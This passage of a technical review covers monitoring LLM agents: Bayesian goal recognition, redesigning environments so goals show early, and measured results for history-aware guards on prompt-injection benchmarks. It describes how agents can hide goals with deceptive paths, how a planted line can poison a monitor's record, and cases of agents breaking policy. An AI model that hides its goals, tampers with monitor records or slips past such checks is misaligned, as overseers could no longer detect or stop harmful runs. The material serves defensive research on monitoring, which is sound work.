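An ordinary planner can find both costs. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker for each observed action. The action turns its marker on only if the agent has already performed the earlier observed actions in order. These markers are history variables, like the office flag. The planner looks for the lowest-cost plan that reaches G with the last marker on, and the lowest-cost plan that reaches G with it off. With 20 possible goals, the planner solves 40 problems, two for each goal.

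The method counts only the most efficient plan that fits the observations and the most efficient plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally efficient plans and only one fits the observations, the likelihood should be 25%, but the method gives 50%.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the recognizer in six domains, using 15 problems for each setting. They chose a hidden goal, generated a plan for it and gave the recognizer between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions. In one domain, a hacker might be trying to break into servers, vandalize them, steal information or do several of these, with about 15 possible goals in each problem. When the recognizer received 10% of the hacker's actions, it always ranked the true goal first, but an average of 1.8 goals shared that rank. With half the actions or more, the true goal always ranked first alone. However, these hackers always followed an optimal plan,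 so they took no extra actions to disguise their goals.

Using a faster planner can make goal inference less accurate. In one puzzle, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. A planner that always finds an optimal plan consistently ranked the right word first, sometimes tied with others, but took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but it never ranked the right word highest when given 10% of the actions, and did so only 73% of the time when given all of them.

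### Three weak signs

Suppose the agent in the customer-list example is stealing the list in 1% of runs and doing maintenance in the rest. Suppose also that each of the three steps is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely during a theft as during maintenance, and that the steps are independent given the agent's goal. Ramírez and Geffner's method with β = 1 gives this ratio for an observation that saves two steps toward one goal and wastes two toward the other.

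Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of theft start at 1 to 99, and each observation multiplies them by 7.4:

| Observed so far | Odds of theft | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.010 | 1% |
| The agent exports the list | 0.075 | 7% |
| It also opens an outside account | 0.55 | 36% |
| It also turns off the upload log | 4.1 | 80% |

No single action is decisive. The final probability is the same whatever order the three actions come in, and it would be 36% if any one of them were missing. An approver that resets its estimate to 1% before each action would get 7% all three times.

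The approver can avoid recalculating from the beginning at each step by keeping only one number, the natural logarithm of the odds. It starts at about −4.6, and each of the three steps adds 2. This number works much like a running budget, except that steps more typical of maintenance reduce it. The amount a step adds is its weight of evidence, which *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) uses to explain to people why a recognizer favors one goal over another.

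The approver also has to choose when to act. Suppose each suspicious step appears in 74% of thefts and 10% of maintenance runs, in a fixed order. Among 10,000 runs, 100 are thefts, and the approver stops a run once the first one, two or three steps have all appeared:

| Steps required | Probability of theft when it stops a run | Thefts stopped, out of 100 | Harmless runs stopped, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
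| 1 | 7% | 74 | 990 |
| 2 | 36% | 55 | 99 |
| 3 | 80% | 40 | 10 |

Waiting for more evidence prevents most of the false alarms but misses more thefts. It also takes time. An approver that needs all three signs can still block the agent from uploading the list as its fourth action, but if the upload comes third, the list will be gone before the third sign appears.

A sensible threshold for stopping the run depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed theft does harm H and a false alarm does harm C, stopping is better on average when the probability of theft exceeds C/(C + H). If a missed theft is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%, and the approver should stop the run at the first sign. If they are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the approver should wait for the third sign.

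Inferring a rarer harm takes more evidence. If only one run in 10,000 is a theft, the same three signs raise the probability of theft to only 4%, and five such signs raise it to 69%.

### Changing the map

Designers can change the environment, rather than improve the recognizer, so that agents reveal their goals sooner. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced this idea and a measure of how long a goal can stay hidden, called worst-case distinctiveness. It is the length of the longest action sequence that begins an optimal plan for at least two goals. Beyond that many steps, the actions of an agent following an optimal plan fit at most one goal.

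A small map shows how this works. A hospital robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right:

```
Laundry      .      Drug store
   .         .          .
   .       Start        .
```

Each destination is three steps away, two up and one sideways in any order. The robot can go up twice before it has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 2. A barrier directly above the start cuts it to 0 because the robot must first go left or right. Both trips still take three steps. If the barrier is one square higher, the robot can still go up once before it turns, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 1.

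The barrier also makes the first step stronger evidence. On the open map, with β = 1, a first step to the right favors the drug store by a factor of about 4.2. A robot going there could just as well have started upward, so the method gives the step to the right a likelihood of only one half. With the barrier in place, the only other possible first step is to the left, and the factor rises to 7.4.

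In an example from Keren and colleagues, airport passengers walk toward domestic or international gates, and a single barrier reduces the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0. To calculate this measure for larger problems, they give a planner two imaginary agents with different goals and a tiny reward for every step the two take together. The reward is too small to justify a detour, so the agents stay together for as long as their optimal plans allow. A second program then tries removing actions from this shared path without making the best plan for any goal worse.

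Given 30 minutes per problem, the program found an improvement in 47% of problems about moving keys around a grid, 21% of navigation problems, 14% of delivery problems and 9% of word puzzles. The average improvement was about 3.4 steps, except in the word puzzles, where it was one. In the remaining problems, either no improvement existed or the search ran out of time.

An office could apply the same idea to an agent's tools. If one copying tool handles both backups and transfers to outsiders, the agent can prepare files for some time before anyone can tell where they are going. If each job had its own tool, and the agent had to open it before touching any files, the first call would show which job it was doing. An agent can also help by choosing plans that reveal its goal, the subject of *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026). Designers can instead use redesign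 to hide goals, since someone being watched may have good reasons to keep a goal private. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats transparency and privacy as two aims of the same kind of search.

### Language models as recognizers

A language model has read about so many ordinary activities that it might recognize a goal without a planner. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested four models on standard planning problems with an average of about 14 possible goals. They compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The landmark method ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already reached. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was ranked first or tied for first:

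| Recognizer | 10% of actions | 50% of actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS looks better than the landmark method at 10%, but partly because it tied more goals for first place, an average of 4.9 compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o did no better with ten times the evidence, and a monitor with this weakness gains little from reading the whole history. The prompt asked for scores before any explanation, which may have put the models at a disadvantage. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking for the explanation first would help.

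Inferring the goal is harder when a user misuses an agent, because the monitor has no short list of goals to choose from. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on runs where a user splits a harmful task into innocuous requests, typically seven. It also records when each monitor first raises an alarm, and counts the alarm as well timed if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that achieves the harmful goal. In one run, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and emails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 14 would be too early, and one after message 68 would be too late.

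These are the results for four monitors built on the model Gemma 4, each with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%:

| What the monitor judged | Harmful runs flagged | First alarm well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 78% | 33% |
| The joint intent of the tasks, with the full history | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the full history | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model call picked from the history | 93% | 50% |

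The two columns may use different alarm thresholds. Pramod and colleagues chose the timing thresholds using the test data, which made the timing results somewhat better than they should be.

The monitor that saw only one message did surprisingly well. In many of these runs the agent does something openly harmful along the way, such as writing the phishing email, so the benchmark is easier for a memoryless check than the customer-list example is. Reading the history helped, but it also led to early alarms. Some of these may have been correct guesses about where the run was heading, but such guesses can be wrong. In a further test, the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful, and monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs with most models.

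A monitor's accuracy also depends on whose goal it tries to infer. In other runs, the harmful instruction was hidden in a tool's output, such as an email. The monitor that judged the joint intent of the tasks ranked a harmful run above a harmless one only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action did so 98.5% of the time.

A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so real runs may differ. Language models also marked where harm began in the split tasks. When Pramod and colleagues had a second model repeat this for 40 runs, it chose the same message as the first in 67.5% of them.

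### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. If the list contains only backups and software updates, the recognizer must classify a theft as one or the other, and more evidence can raise the probability it assigns to a wrong goal. Pramod and colleagues say that nobody can know every harmful intent in advance, so any safety specification built from a list of such intents is incomplete.

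*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) lets new sets of goals arrive over time, but someone still has to supply them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a language model propose the hypotheses and then update their probabilities after each action. This makes the list of hypotheses more flexible, but a harmful goal that the model doesn't propose still gets no probability.

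Even a complete record of actions may fit several goals. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025), which extracts users' intentions from what they do on screen, gives the example of a user who may have chosen a flight for its price or for its departure time. Evidence from inside an agent might sometimes show which goal it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recovered the goal's location and planned action sequences from a language-model agent's internal activity, but in a simple grid world.

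### Clumsy agents and repeated evidence

Agents also make mistakes. Keren and colleagues' original measure assumes that every agent takes an optimal path, an assumption they relaxed in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015). Ramírez and Geffner's method allows for detours but not for every kind of failure. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) points out that the planning approach assumes the agent can still reach every goal from its current state. If a thief accidentally deletes the only copy of the customer list, no plan for theft fits the observations, so the method assigns theft a probability of zero even though it was the goal.

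The rise from 1% to 80% depends on the three signs being independent. If a single script exports the list, opens the account and turns off the log, then seeing the first step makes the other two certain, whatever the agent's goal. The later steps therefore add no information, and the probability of theft stays at 7%. Ramírez and Geffner's method calculates one likelihood for the whole sequence instead of simply multiplying the signs together. A person or language model that treats each step as a new reason for suspicion can easily count the same evidence three times.

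### Agents that hide their goals

In *What's the Context?*, a survey of assumptions in goal recognition, Masters and Vered ask whether the agent knows it is being observed and whether it is cooperative or adversarial. Either can change what an action reveals. On the hospital map with the barrier, a robot going to the drug store can first walk to the laundry and then turn right. This route takes five steps instead of three, and its first three steps are the same as those of a laundry trip. The recognizer assumes that robots prefer short routes, so it treats the first step left as evidence against the drug store, by a factor of 7.4.

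*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes earlier work by Masters and Sardina, who call a step deceptive if the real goal doesn't yet look more probable than every other goal. Every path has a last deceptive step, though it may be the starting point. If that step comes just before the harm, an approver has almost no time to act. If the agent is as likely to take each step as a harmless agent would be, watching its steps doesn't change the probability that its goal is harmful, as Xu's bound on monitors also implies.

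### Recognition alongside written rules

A rule against uploading the customer list covers only uploads. A recognizer that looks for the goal "get the customer list out of the company" can also flag an agent that starts copying names into a web form, even if no rule prohibits that. It can do this before the last step, and nobody has to list every way to steal the list.

In exchange, the office gives up the certainty of its automaton, which blocks every Send after a Read if its record is right. A recognizer with a threshold of 80% lets a run continue at 79%, and even if its probabilities are accurate, up to one in five of the runs it stops may be harmless. The recognizer is therefore better suited to deciding when to hold an upload and ask a person than to replacing a rule against uploads.

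Recognition also depends on the agent having a harmful goal. An agent that attaches the customer list to an email by mistake leaks the same data a thief would, but its earlier actions were aimed at sending the right file.

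## What has been measured on language-model agents

Most checks that developers put on agents examine little beyond the proposed tool call. Kekatos and colleagues list typical rules, such as blocking payments above a certain amount, allowing only the tools that a task needs, or asking the user before any deletion. Such a rule uses only the pending call and, at most, a flag set by an earlier step. Other checks use far more information. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, every earlier action and its result, and the proposed action. Agent-C can also look up facts outside the run, such as who owns an order.

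A check needs some of this extra input to enforce even the office rule. The input may still fail to prevent some harm in practice, because an agent's record may be incomplete or false, and the judge is often a language model that may use the record badly.

Some researchers replay recordings of finished runs and note where a check would have raised an alarm. This requires no new runs and lets them compare several checks on identical behavior, but it can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked. Others apply the check while the agent is running, so the agent can try another route if it is blocked.

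### Five general rules on recorded attacks

AgentDojo gives agents tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and hides an attacker's instructions in some of the data the agents read. Kekatos and colleagues replayed its recordings of GPT-4o without any defense, which included 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 without. According to AgentDojo's labels, 1,931 of the attacks succeeded. The monitor applied the five general approval rules described earlier.

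At least one rule flagged 1,354 of the successful attacks (70.1%), but the rules also flagged 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%, with a 95% interval from 22.0% to 37.8%). Across 22 models in the collection, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs.

AgentDojo records no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action regardless of history. An alarm came before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, but some of those alarms may therefore have been about an earlier, harmless email or payment.

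The approvals are missing because users had little or no chance to give them. AgentDojo allows the user one message per run, before the agent does anything. STAC, a set of 483 attacks spread over several tool calls, allows more messages, but in only three of its runs did the user give permission before the harmful step. By contrast, τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to ask before changing anything, and in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%), the customer gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

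On STAC, the same rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 runs (71.8%, interval 67.7% to 75.7%). STAC contains only attacks, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The rules did much worse on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that its makers labeled safe or unsafe. They flagged 23.6% of the 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of the 270 safe ones. Most of the harm in R-Judge is in what the agent wrote, such as unsafe advice, which no rule about types of action can detect.

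### Was the payee already known?

Kekatos and colleagues also tested rules that do depend on earlier steps. They describe two banking runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier that appears in the past transactions, and in the other it goes to an account mentioned only in an email. An approver that reads only the transfer can't distinguish the two runs.

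The general rule flags any payment without an approval, while the more specific one flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the account data. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged, out of 576 | Benign runs flagged, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without an approval | 79.2% (75.7–82.3) | 44% (26.7–62.9) |
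| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% (66.1–73.6) | 24% (11.5–43.4) |

The payee rule avoided five false alarms but missed 53 more attacks. Ignoring alarms at random would also have lowered the benign alarm rate, but doing so until detection fell to the same 70.0% would have left that rate at about 39%, higher than under the payee rule. The payee's history therefore helps distinguish attacks from benign activity.

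With 25 benign runs, the false-alarm intervals for the two rules overlap widely, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 benign banking runs from many models. The payee rule, which can only drop alarms that the general rule raises, removed the alarm in 75 of them. Many of the 700 runs are different models doing the same tasks, which makes them weaker evidence than 700 separate tasks would be.

A similar rule for email flagged a message only if it went to someone who had not appeared in the user's contacts or calendar. False alarms fell from seven to five out of 46 runs, and the detection rate fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

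Both kinds of rule depend on how the monitor classifies tools. Across four ways of assigning tools to types of action, the general rules' detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and their rate of alarms on benign activity ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

### When the record itself is false

The payee rule works only if an attacker can't add names to the list of known payees. The planted line described earlier did this to the first version of the check. The line doesn't need to influence the agent, because its only purpose is to change the monitor's stored record.

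Kekatos and colleagues tested the repaired version, which ties each payee to a lookup, by repeating the attack on 403 flagged banking runs and 203 flagged email runs. The attack never worked, and detection and alarms on benign runs did not change. The repair covers only the kind of attack they tested, and it would fail if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

The two versions gave identical verdicts on recordings that nobody had tampered with, so a benchmark without attacks on the monitor can't distinguish a sound rule from an unsound one.

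Other safeguards need information that the benchmarks lack. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge record the order of calls but not the time of each one. They also don't record the state of the system before and after an action, or whether anyone could reverse it. Rules with time limits, such as consent that lapses after 24 hours, could run only on logs that the researchers wrote themselves. They propose recording twelve fields for every event:

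- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the action, its object and its recipient
- where the data came from and how far to trust that source
- the approval that covers the action
- the state before and after

Besides adding the fields, AgentDojo would have to let its users answer the agent. Otherwise the approval field would stay empty.

### Harmful runs in which every call passed

In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that a check on single calls had missed. They started from SafeScientist, a system in which language models plan experiments, call scientific tools and write up the results, while a monitor judges each tool call separately. Running it with Qwen2.5-72B, they found 80 tasks in which the monitor approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. Their verifier, which reads all the earlier calls before judging a new one, caught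 63 of the 80 (78.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 86%).

In one biology task, the agent made three requests to databases and prediction tools. The old monitor approved all three, but the new verifier blocked the third because of what the requests were leading to as a series.

The 80 tasks are all ones that the old monitor missed, so they exaggerate the difference between it and the new verifier. The new verifier also judges whether the research request itself is harmful, so history may not account for all 63 successes. Because the benchmark consists of risky tasks, the result doesn't show how often the verifier would block ordinary research.

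GPT-4o's labels are uncertain too. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in materials science and physics.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) isolated the effect of rules about combinations more cleanly, though with only 20 scenarios. Twelve depend on a single call, and eight depend on how several calls fit together. For example, an agent may read a database and may update an outside project site, but must not move records from the database to the site. A hand-written program with the full set of rules judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Without the rules about combinations, it still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but only four of the eight combinations, and all four errors let a forbidden workflow through.

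In this test, the program judged written scenarios, and no agent ran. Ravindran and Deochake chose the scenarios, the correct answers and the rules. As with Zhu and Wang's workflows, the perfect score mainly confirms that the rules work as intended.

It is harder to remove only the history from a learned guard. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a guard around a small recurrent neural network that compresses the run so far into a fixed-size state and updates it at every step. On one benchmark of recorded runs, the guard flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs and 9.8% of safe ones. Without the recurrent network, it flagged every unsafe run but also 73.7% of the safe ones. A language model proposed the labels for dangerous steps, and two people reviewed them.

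A high false-alarm rate can come from poor training as well as from missing history. Another version of the guard kept the recurrent network but skipped the first stage of its training, and it flagged 92.0% of safe runs.

### Rules enforced on working agents

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on agents that were actually running. The agents handled 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer. The researchers translated τ-bench's written policies into Agent-C's rules and measured how often agents obeyed them. A task counted as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy throughout:

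| Agent and tasks | Obeyed the policy without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Every run with Agent-C obeyed the policy. Given the proof described earlier, this mostly confirms that the software works as designed. Completion rates also rose slightly, which is more informative because a strict check could easily have stopped agents from finishing their work. Without Agent-C, a task finished by breaking a rule would have counted as a failure. This may explain part of the rise, so the figures don't show that agents finished more tasks overall.

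Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, and listed by hand the actions that would count as harmful. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a harmful action in five of the 17 retail tasks. With Agent-C, no agent took any. In one task, the customer insisted on a refund to an account other than the one used to pay, and Sonnet attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it.

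Having a second language model check the agent's calls increased obedience to the policy but reduced task completion. On the ordinary retail tasks, a smaller agent, Qwen3-32B, obeyed the policy in 37.7% of runs and completed the task while obeying it in 25.5%. With DynaGuard, a language model that judged calls against the written policy, those figures were 77.1% and 9.6%. With Agent-C, they were 100% and 53.3%. Both checks started from the same policy, but people had already turned it into exact rules for Agent-C. Runs with Agent-C were also slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task compared with 333 for the unguarded agent.

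### Having the evidence and using it

Many checks fall far short of what their information allows, as Xu's monitors and one of the nine judges of the scheduling example did.

Ravindran and Deochake gave a language model the same facts about their 20 scenarios that the hand-written program had used. When the prompt also stated the rules, including which combinations were dangerous, the model judged all 20 correctly. With the facts but not the rules, it judged 15 correctly, blocking four harmless scenarios and allowing one harmful scenario.

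A guard that is good at judging finished runs may not be good at judging the next action. Zheng and colleagues, who built StepGuard, compared a guard called AgentDoG with the general model it was trained from. AgentDoG was more accurate on finished runs (74.1% compared with 70.5%) but much less accurate on proposed actions (52.5% compared with 79.3%). In a further analysis, it caught 98.8% of unsafe actions but approved only 26.5% of safe ones. A guard like that would stop nearly all ordinary work, however much history it received.

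StepGuard did better with a live agent. On AgentDojo, it cut the share of successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many of its tasks as before. On AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things directly, the benchmark's score for malicious behavior fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Another guard reduced completion of harmless tasks to 18.7%. These results use the benchmarks' own definitions of an attack and a completed task. StepGuard received the full history in every test, so the results don't show how much of its success came from the history.

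Extra evidence can also make verdicts worse. In another test, Ravindran and Deochake used their rules to decide which of 16 tools an agent should have at all. Eight of the tools were harmless and eight were malicious copies. Using the tools' descriptions and observed behavior, the rules rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. When source code analysis was added, they rejected a seventh malicious tool but also two harmless ones. The code showed powers, such as running other programs, that ordinary administrative tools also need.

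In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked language models, acting as monitors, to find errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics problems. Telling eight monitors the correct final answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. The gain came from solutions with wrong answers, and the monitors got no better at noticing errors in solutions that still reached the right answer.

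The researchers then gave seven monitors the solutions with wrong answers and told them that each answer was known to be correct. As with the planted payee, the monitors did worse when they trusted a false fact than when the fact was missing. They flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer.

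### A verdict at every step

False alarms can add up over a run just as small risks do. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 30 steps has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 5%, the guard could wrongly flag only about 0.17% of harmless actions. Checking every action also gives a guard more chances to catch real harm, so overall accuracy can rise or fall.

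Yeadon and colleagues measured it on the physics solutions. The monitors either read a whole solution and gave one verdict, or read it one step at a time and judged each step as it appeared. A single objection was enough to flag the solution:

| Average over the monitors | Whole solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| Solutions with errors that they missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |
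| First error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |

Yeadon and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the monitors having less context. The stepwise version hid the later steps, divided the solution into pieces, asked for a verdict on each piece and added up the objections, so any of these changes could have caused the difference. The monitors could still read all the earlier steps each time, so the experiment didn't test how much remembering them helps. The researchers conclude only that monitoring a run as it happens can be much harder than tests on finished runs suggest.

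False alarms came mainly from the weaker monitors. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, while Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

The correct labels were hard to establish. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated all 237. The two methods agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The solutions are written arguments, so a guard that judges an agent's actions may face different difficulties.

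A guard that judges every step of a run has many chances to raise a false alarm. Its designer can account for this by setting the threshold for whole runs instead of single steps. Lin and colleagues did this by recording the highest risk score each safe run reached at any step. Suppose there are 99 such runs and the target is a false alarm in at most 5% of safe runs. The designer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the threshold. A new safe run then has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding it, provided the run comes from the same kind of work as the old ones.

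Lin and colleagues set the guard's thresholds on runs from one benchmark. With the same thresholds, the guard raised false alarms on 3.7% of other safe runs from that benchmark, but on 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% of safe runs from three other benchmarks.

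## Rewards that depend on history

A guard can block a harmful action, but the agent may keep proposing it. Training can change what the agent proposes. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a policy that earns a high total reward. If the reward depends only on the latest action, it doesn't account for the harms that a memoryless approver misses.

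### The Markov assumption

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. In this model, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018, *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*). Such a reward is called Markovian.

Suppose the office wants a Send to earn −10 if a Read came before it and +1 otherwise. If the screen shows only whether the confidential file is open, it looks the same before a Read as it does after the agent has read the file and closed it, but a Send should earn +1 in the first case and −10 in the second. No function of only the current screen and action can give both rewards, so the reward is non-Markovian.

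An agent that chooses its actions from the screen alone cannot learn the rule either. Suppose that in a fraction p of runs, the user first has it Read the file and close it. A Send from the closed-file screen then earns an average of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p.

If p is below 1/11, the agent learns to Send whenever the file is closed, even after a Read. If p is above 1/11, it learns never to Send. A memoryless approver likewise has to either permit the leak or block harmless messages.

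Any reward becomes Markovian if the state contains the whole history. But the number of possible histories is unlimited, so a designer can't list a reward for each one, and an agent rarely meets the same long history twice.

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) took a more efficient approach. They attached rewards to formulas of temporal logic and gave an algorithm that turns a task with such rewards into an equivalent Markov decision process. In the office example, "Send, and once Read" would have a reward of −10, and "Send, and not once Read" would have a reward of +1.

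Brafman and colleagues give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it. If the state records whether anyone has asked, the reward is Markovian again. Most training algorithms slow down as the number of states grows, so the challenge is to add as few states as possible. The 1996 algorithm is designed to keep the enlarged process small but does not always find the smallest one. Brafman and colleagues find the smallest one by building an automaton for each formula and minimizing that automaton.

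### A reward machine for the office

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a finite-state machine that produces the rewards directly. It consists of:

- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state and sometimes terminal states that end the run
- a set of events, such as Read and Send
- a transition function, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the latest events
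- a reward function, which gives the reward for that step

A separate labeling function takes the environment's state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards, and returns the events that occurred.

The machine for the office example needs two states:

| Machine state | Read | Send | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Read yet | 0, move to "Read done" | +1, stay | 0, stay |
| Read done | 0, stay | −10, stay | 0, stay |

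Two runs with the same three actions in different orders can earn different totals. In the run Send, Read, Other, the Send earns +1 and leaves the machine in "no Read yet". The Read then earns 0 and moves the machine to "Read done", and the Other earns 0, for a total of 1. In the run Read, Other, Send, the Read moves the machine to "Read done" before the Send, so the Send earns −10 and the total is −10.

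This is the security automaton for the office rule, with numbers and a transition for the forbidden Send added. The machine penalizes the leak but doesn't prevent it. If the leaking message also completed a job worth 15, the agent would earn more by leaking.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general version, in which each machine state selects a reward function instead of a number. The reward can then also depend on details of the environment, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

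### Making the reward Markovian again

The agent can use an ordinary learning algorithm if it sees the pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's. This is the same product that a monitor uses, except that the machine reads labeled events. When an action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves to

u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)),

where L is the labeling function and δ is the transition function. The reward depends only on u and what happened in this step, so no earlier history matters. In the office, a Send from (closed, no Read yet) earns +1 and a Send from (closed, Read done) earns −10. The agent can learn a different action for each pair, although the screen is the same in both.

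Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected total reward in this enlarged process as in the original environment with the machine attached. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process will therefore find the best one here too. But the policy takes the machine's state as an input, so after training ends, either somebody has to keep the machine running or the agent has to work out that state itself.

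### Learning from other machine states

The simplest method, which Toro Icarte and colleagues use as their baseline, treats the pair as a single state and ignores how the machine works. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the total discounted reward it will earn if it takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way toward

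r + γ × max Q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

Each step updates only the machine state that the agent was in. But the designer knows the whole machine, so a program can calculate what the same step would have earned in every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. After an action takes the environment from s to s′, it does the following for every machine state ū:

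1. Find the next machine state, δ(ū, L(s, a, s′)).
2. Find the reward that the machine would have given from ū.
3. Update Q(s, ū, a) as if the agent had been in ū.

Suppose the office agent Sends a message before it Reads anything. It earns +1, and CRM also updates the agent's estimate for Sending in the "Read done" state, using the reward of −10 that Sending would earn there. The agent can therefore learn not to Send after a Read without ever leaking the file. This works because the environment responds to the action the same way whichever state the machine is in.

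Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof assumes a table with a separate estimate for each state and action, so it does not cover the neural networks that larger problems require.

### Running laps with a simulated robot

The main comparison used Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints. The robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It earned 1,000 for each lap, minus small penalties for using force. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared three methods, all built on the same deep learning algorithm, DDPG, and averaged the results over 20 training runs:

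| Method | Laps by the end of training |
|---|---|
| CRM | About 9 |
| Separate policies for each machine transition | About 6 |
| DDPG on the pairs, without using the machine's structure | No better than random |

The baseline did no better after 30 million steps, which took over three days of computing. Completing even one lap by chance was probably hard, so the robot had little reward to learn from. CRM helped because a robot that happened to reach one end while trying to reach the other could still learn from that experience.

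The second method trained a separate policy for reaching each end of the track and another policy to choose between them. The first two policies learned to arrive as fast as possible, so the robot overshot and had to slow down before turning. With CRM, the robot learned to slow down before it arrived.

The methods ranked differently in a task designed to suit the separate policies. The robot had to pass four points on its way to a fifth, and received the large reward only at the end. With separate policies, it received some reward at every point and reached the end in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, because updating the other machine states rarely produced any new reward.

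CRM can also take much longer per step because it makes more updates. On a small grid with four tasks, training took 32 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the baseline. On ten tasks in a continuous environment with moving balls, it took 23 hours, compared with 3 hours for the baseline.

### Learned machines and noisy rewards

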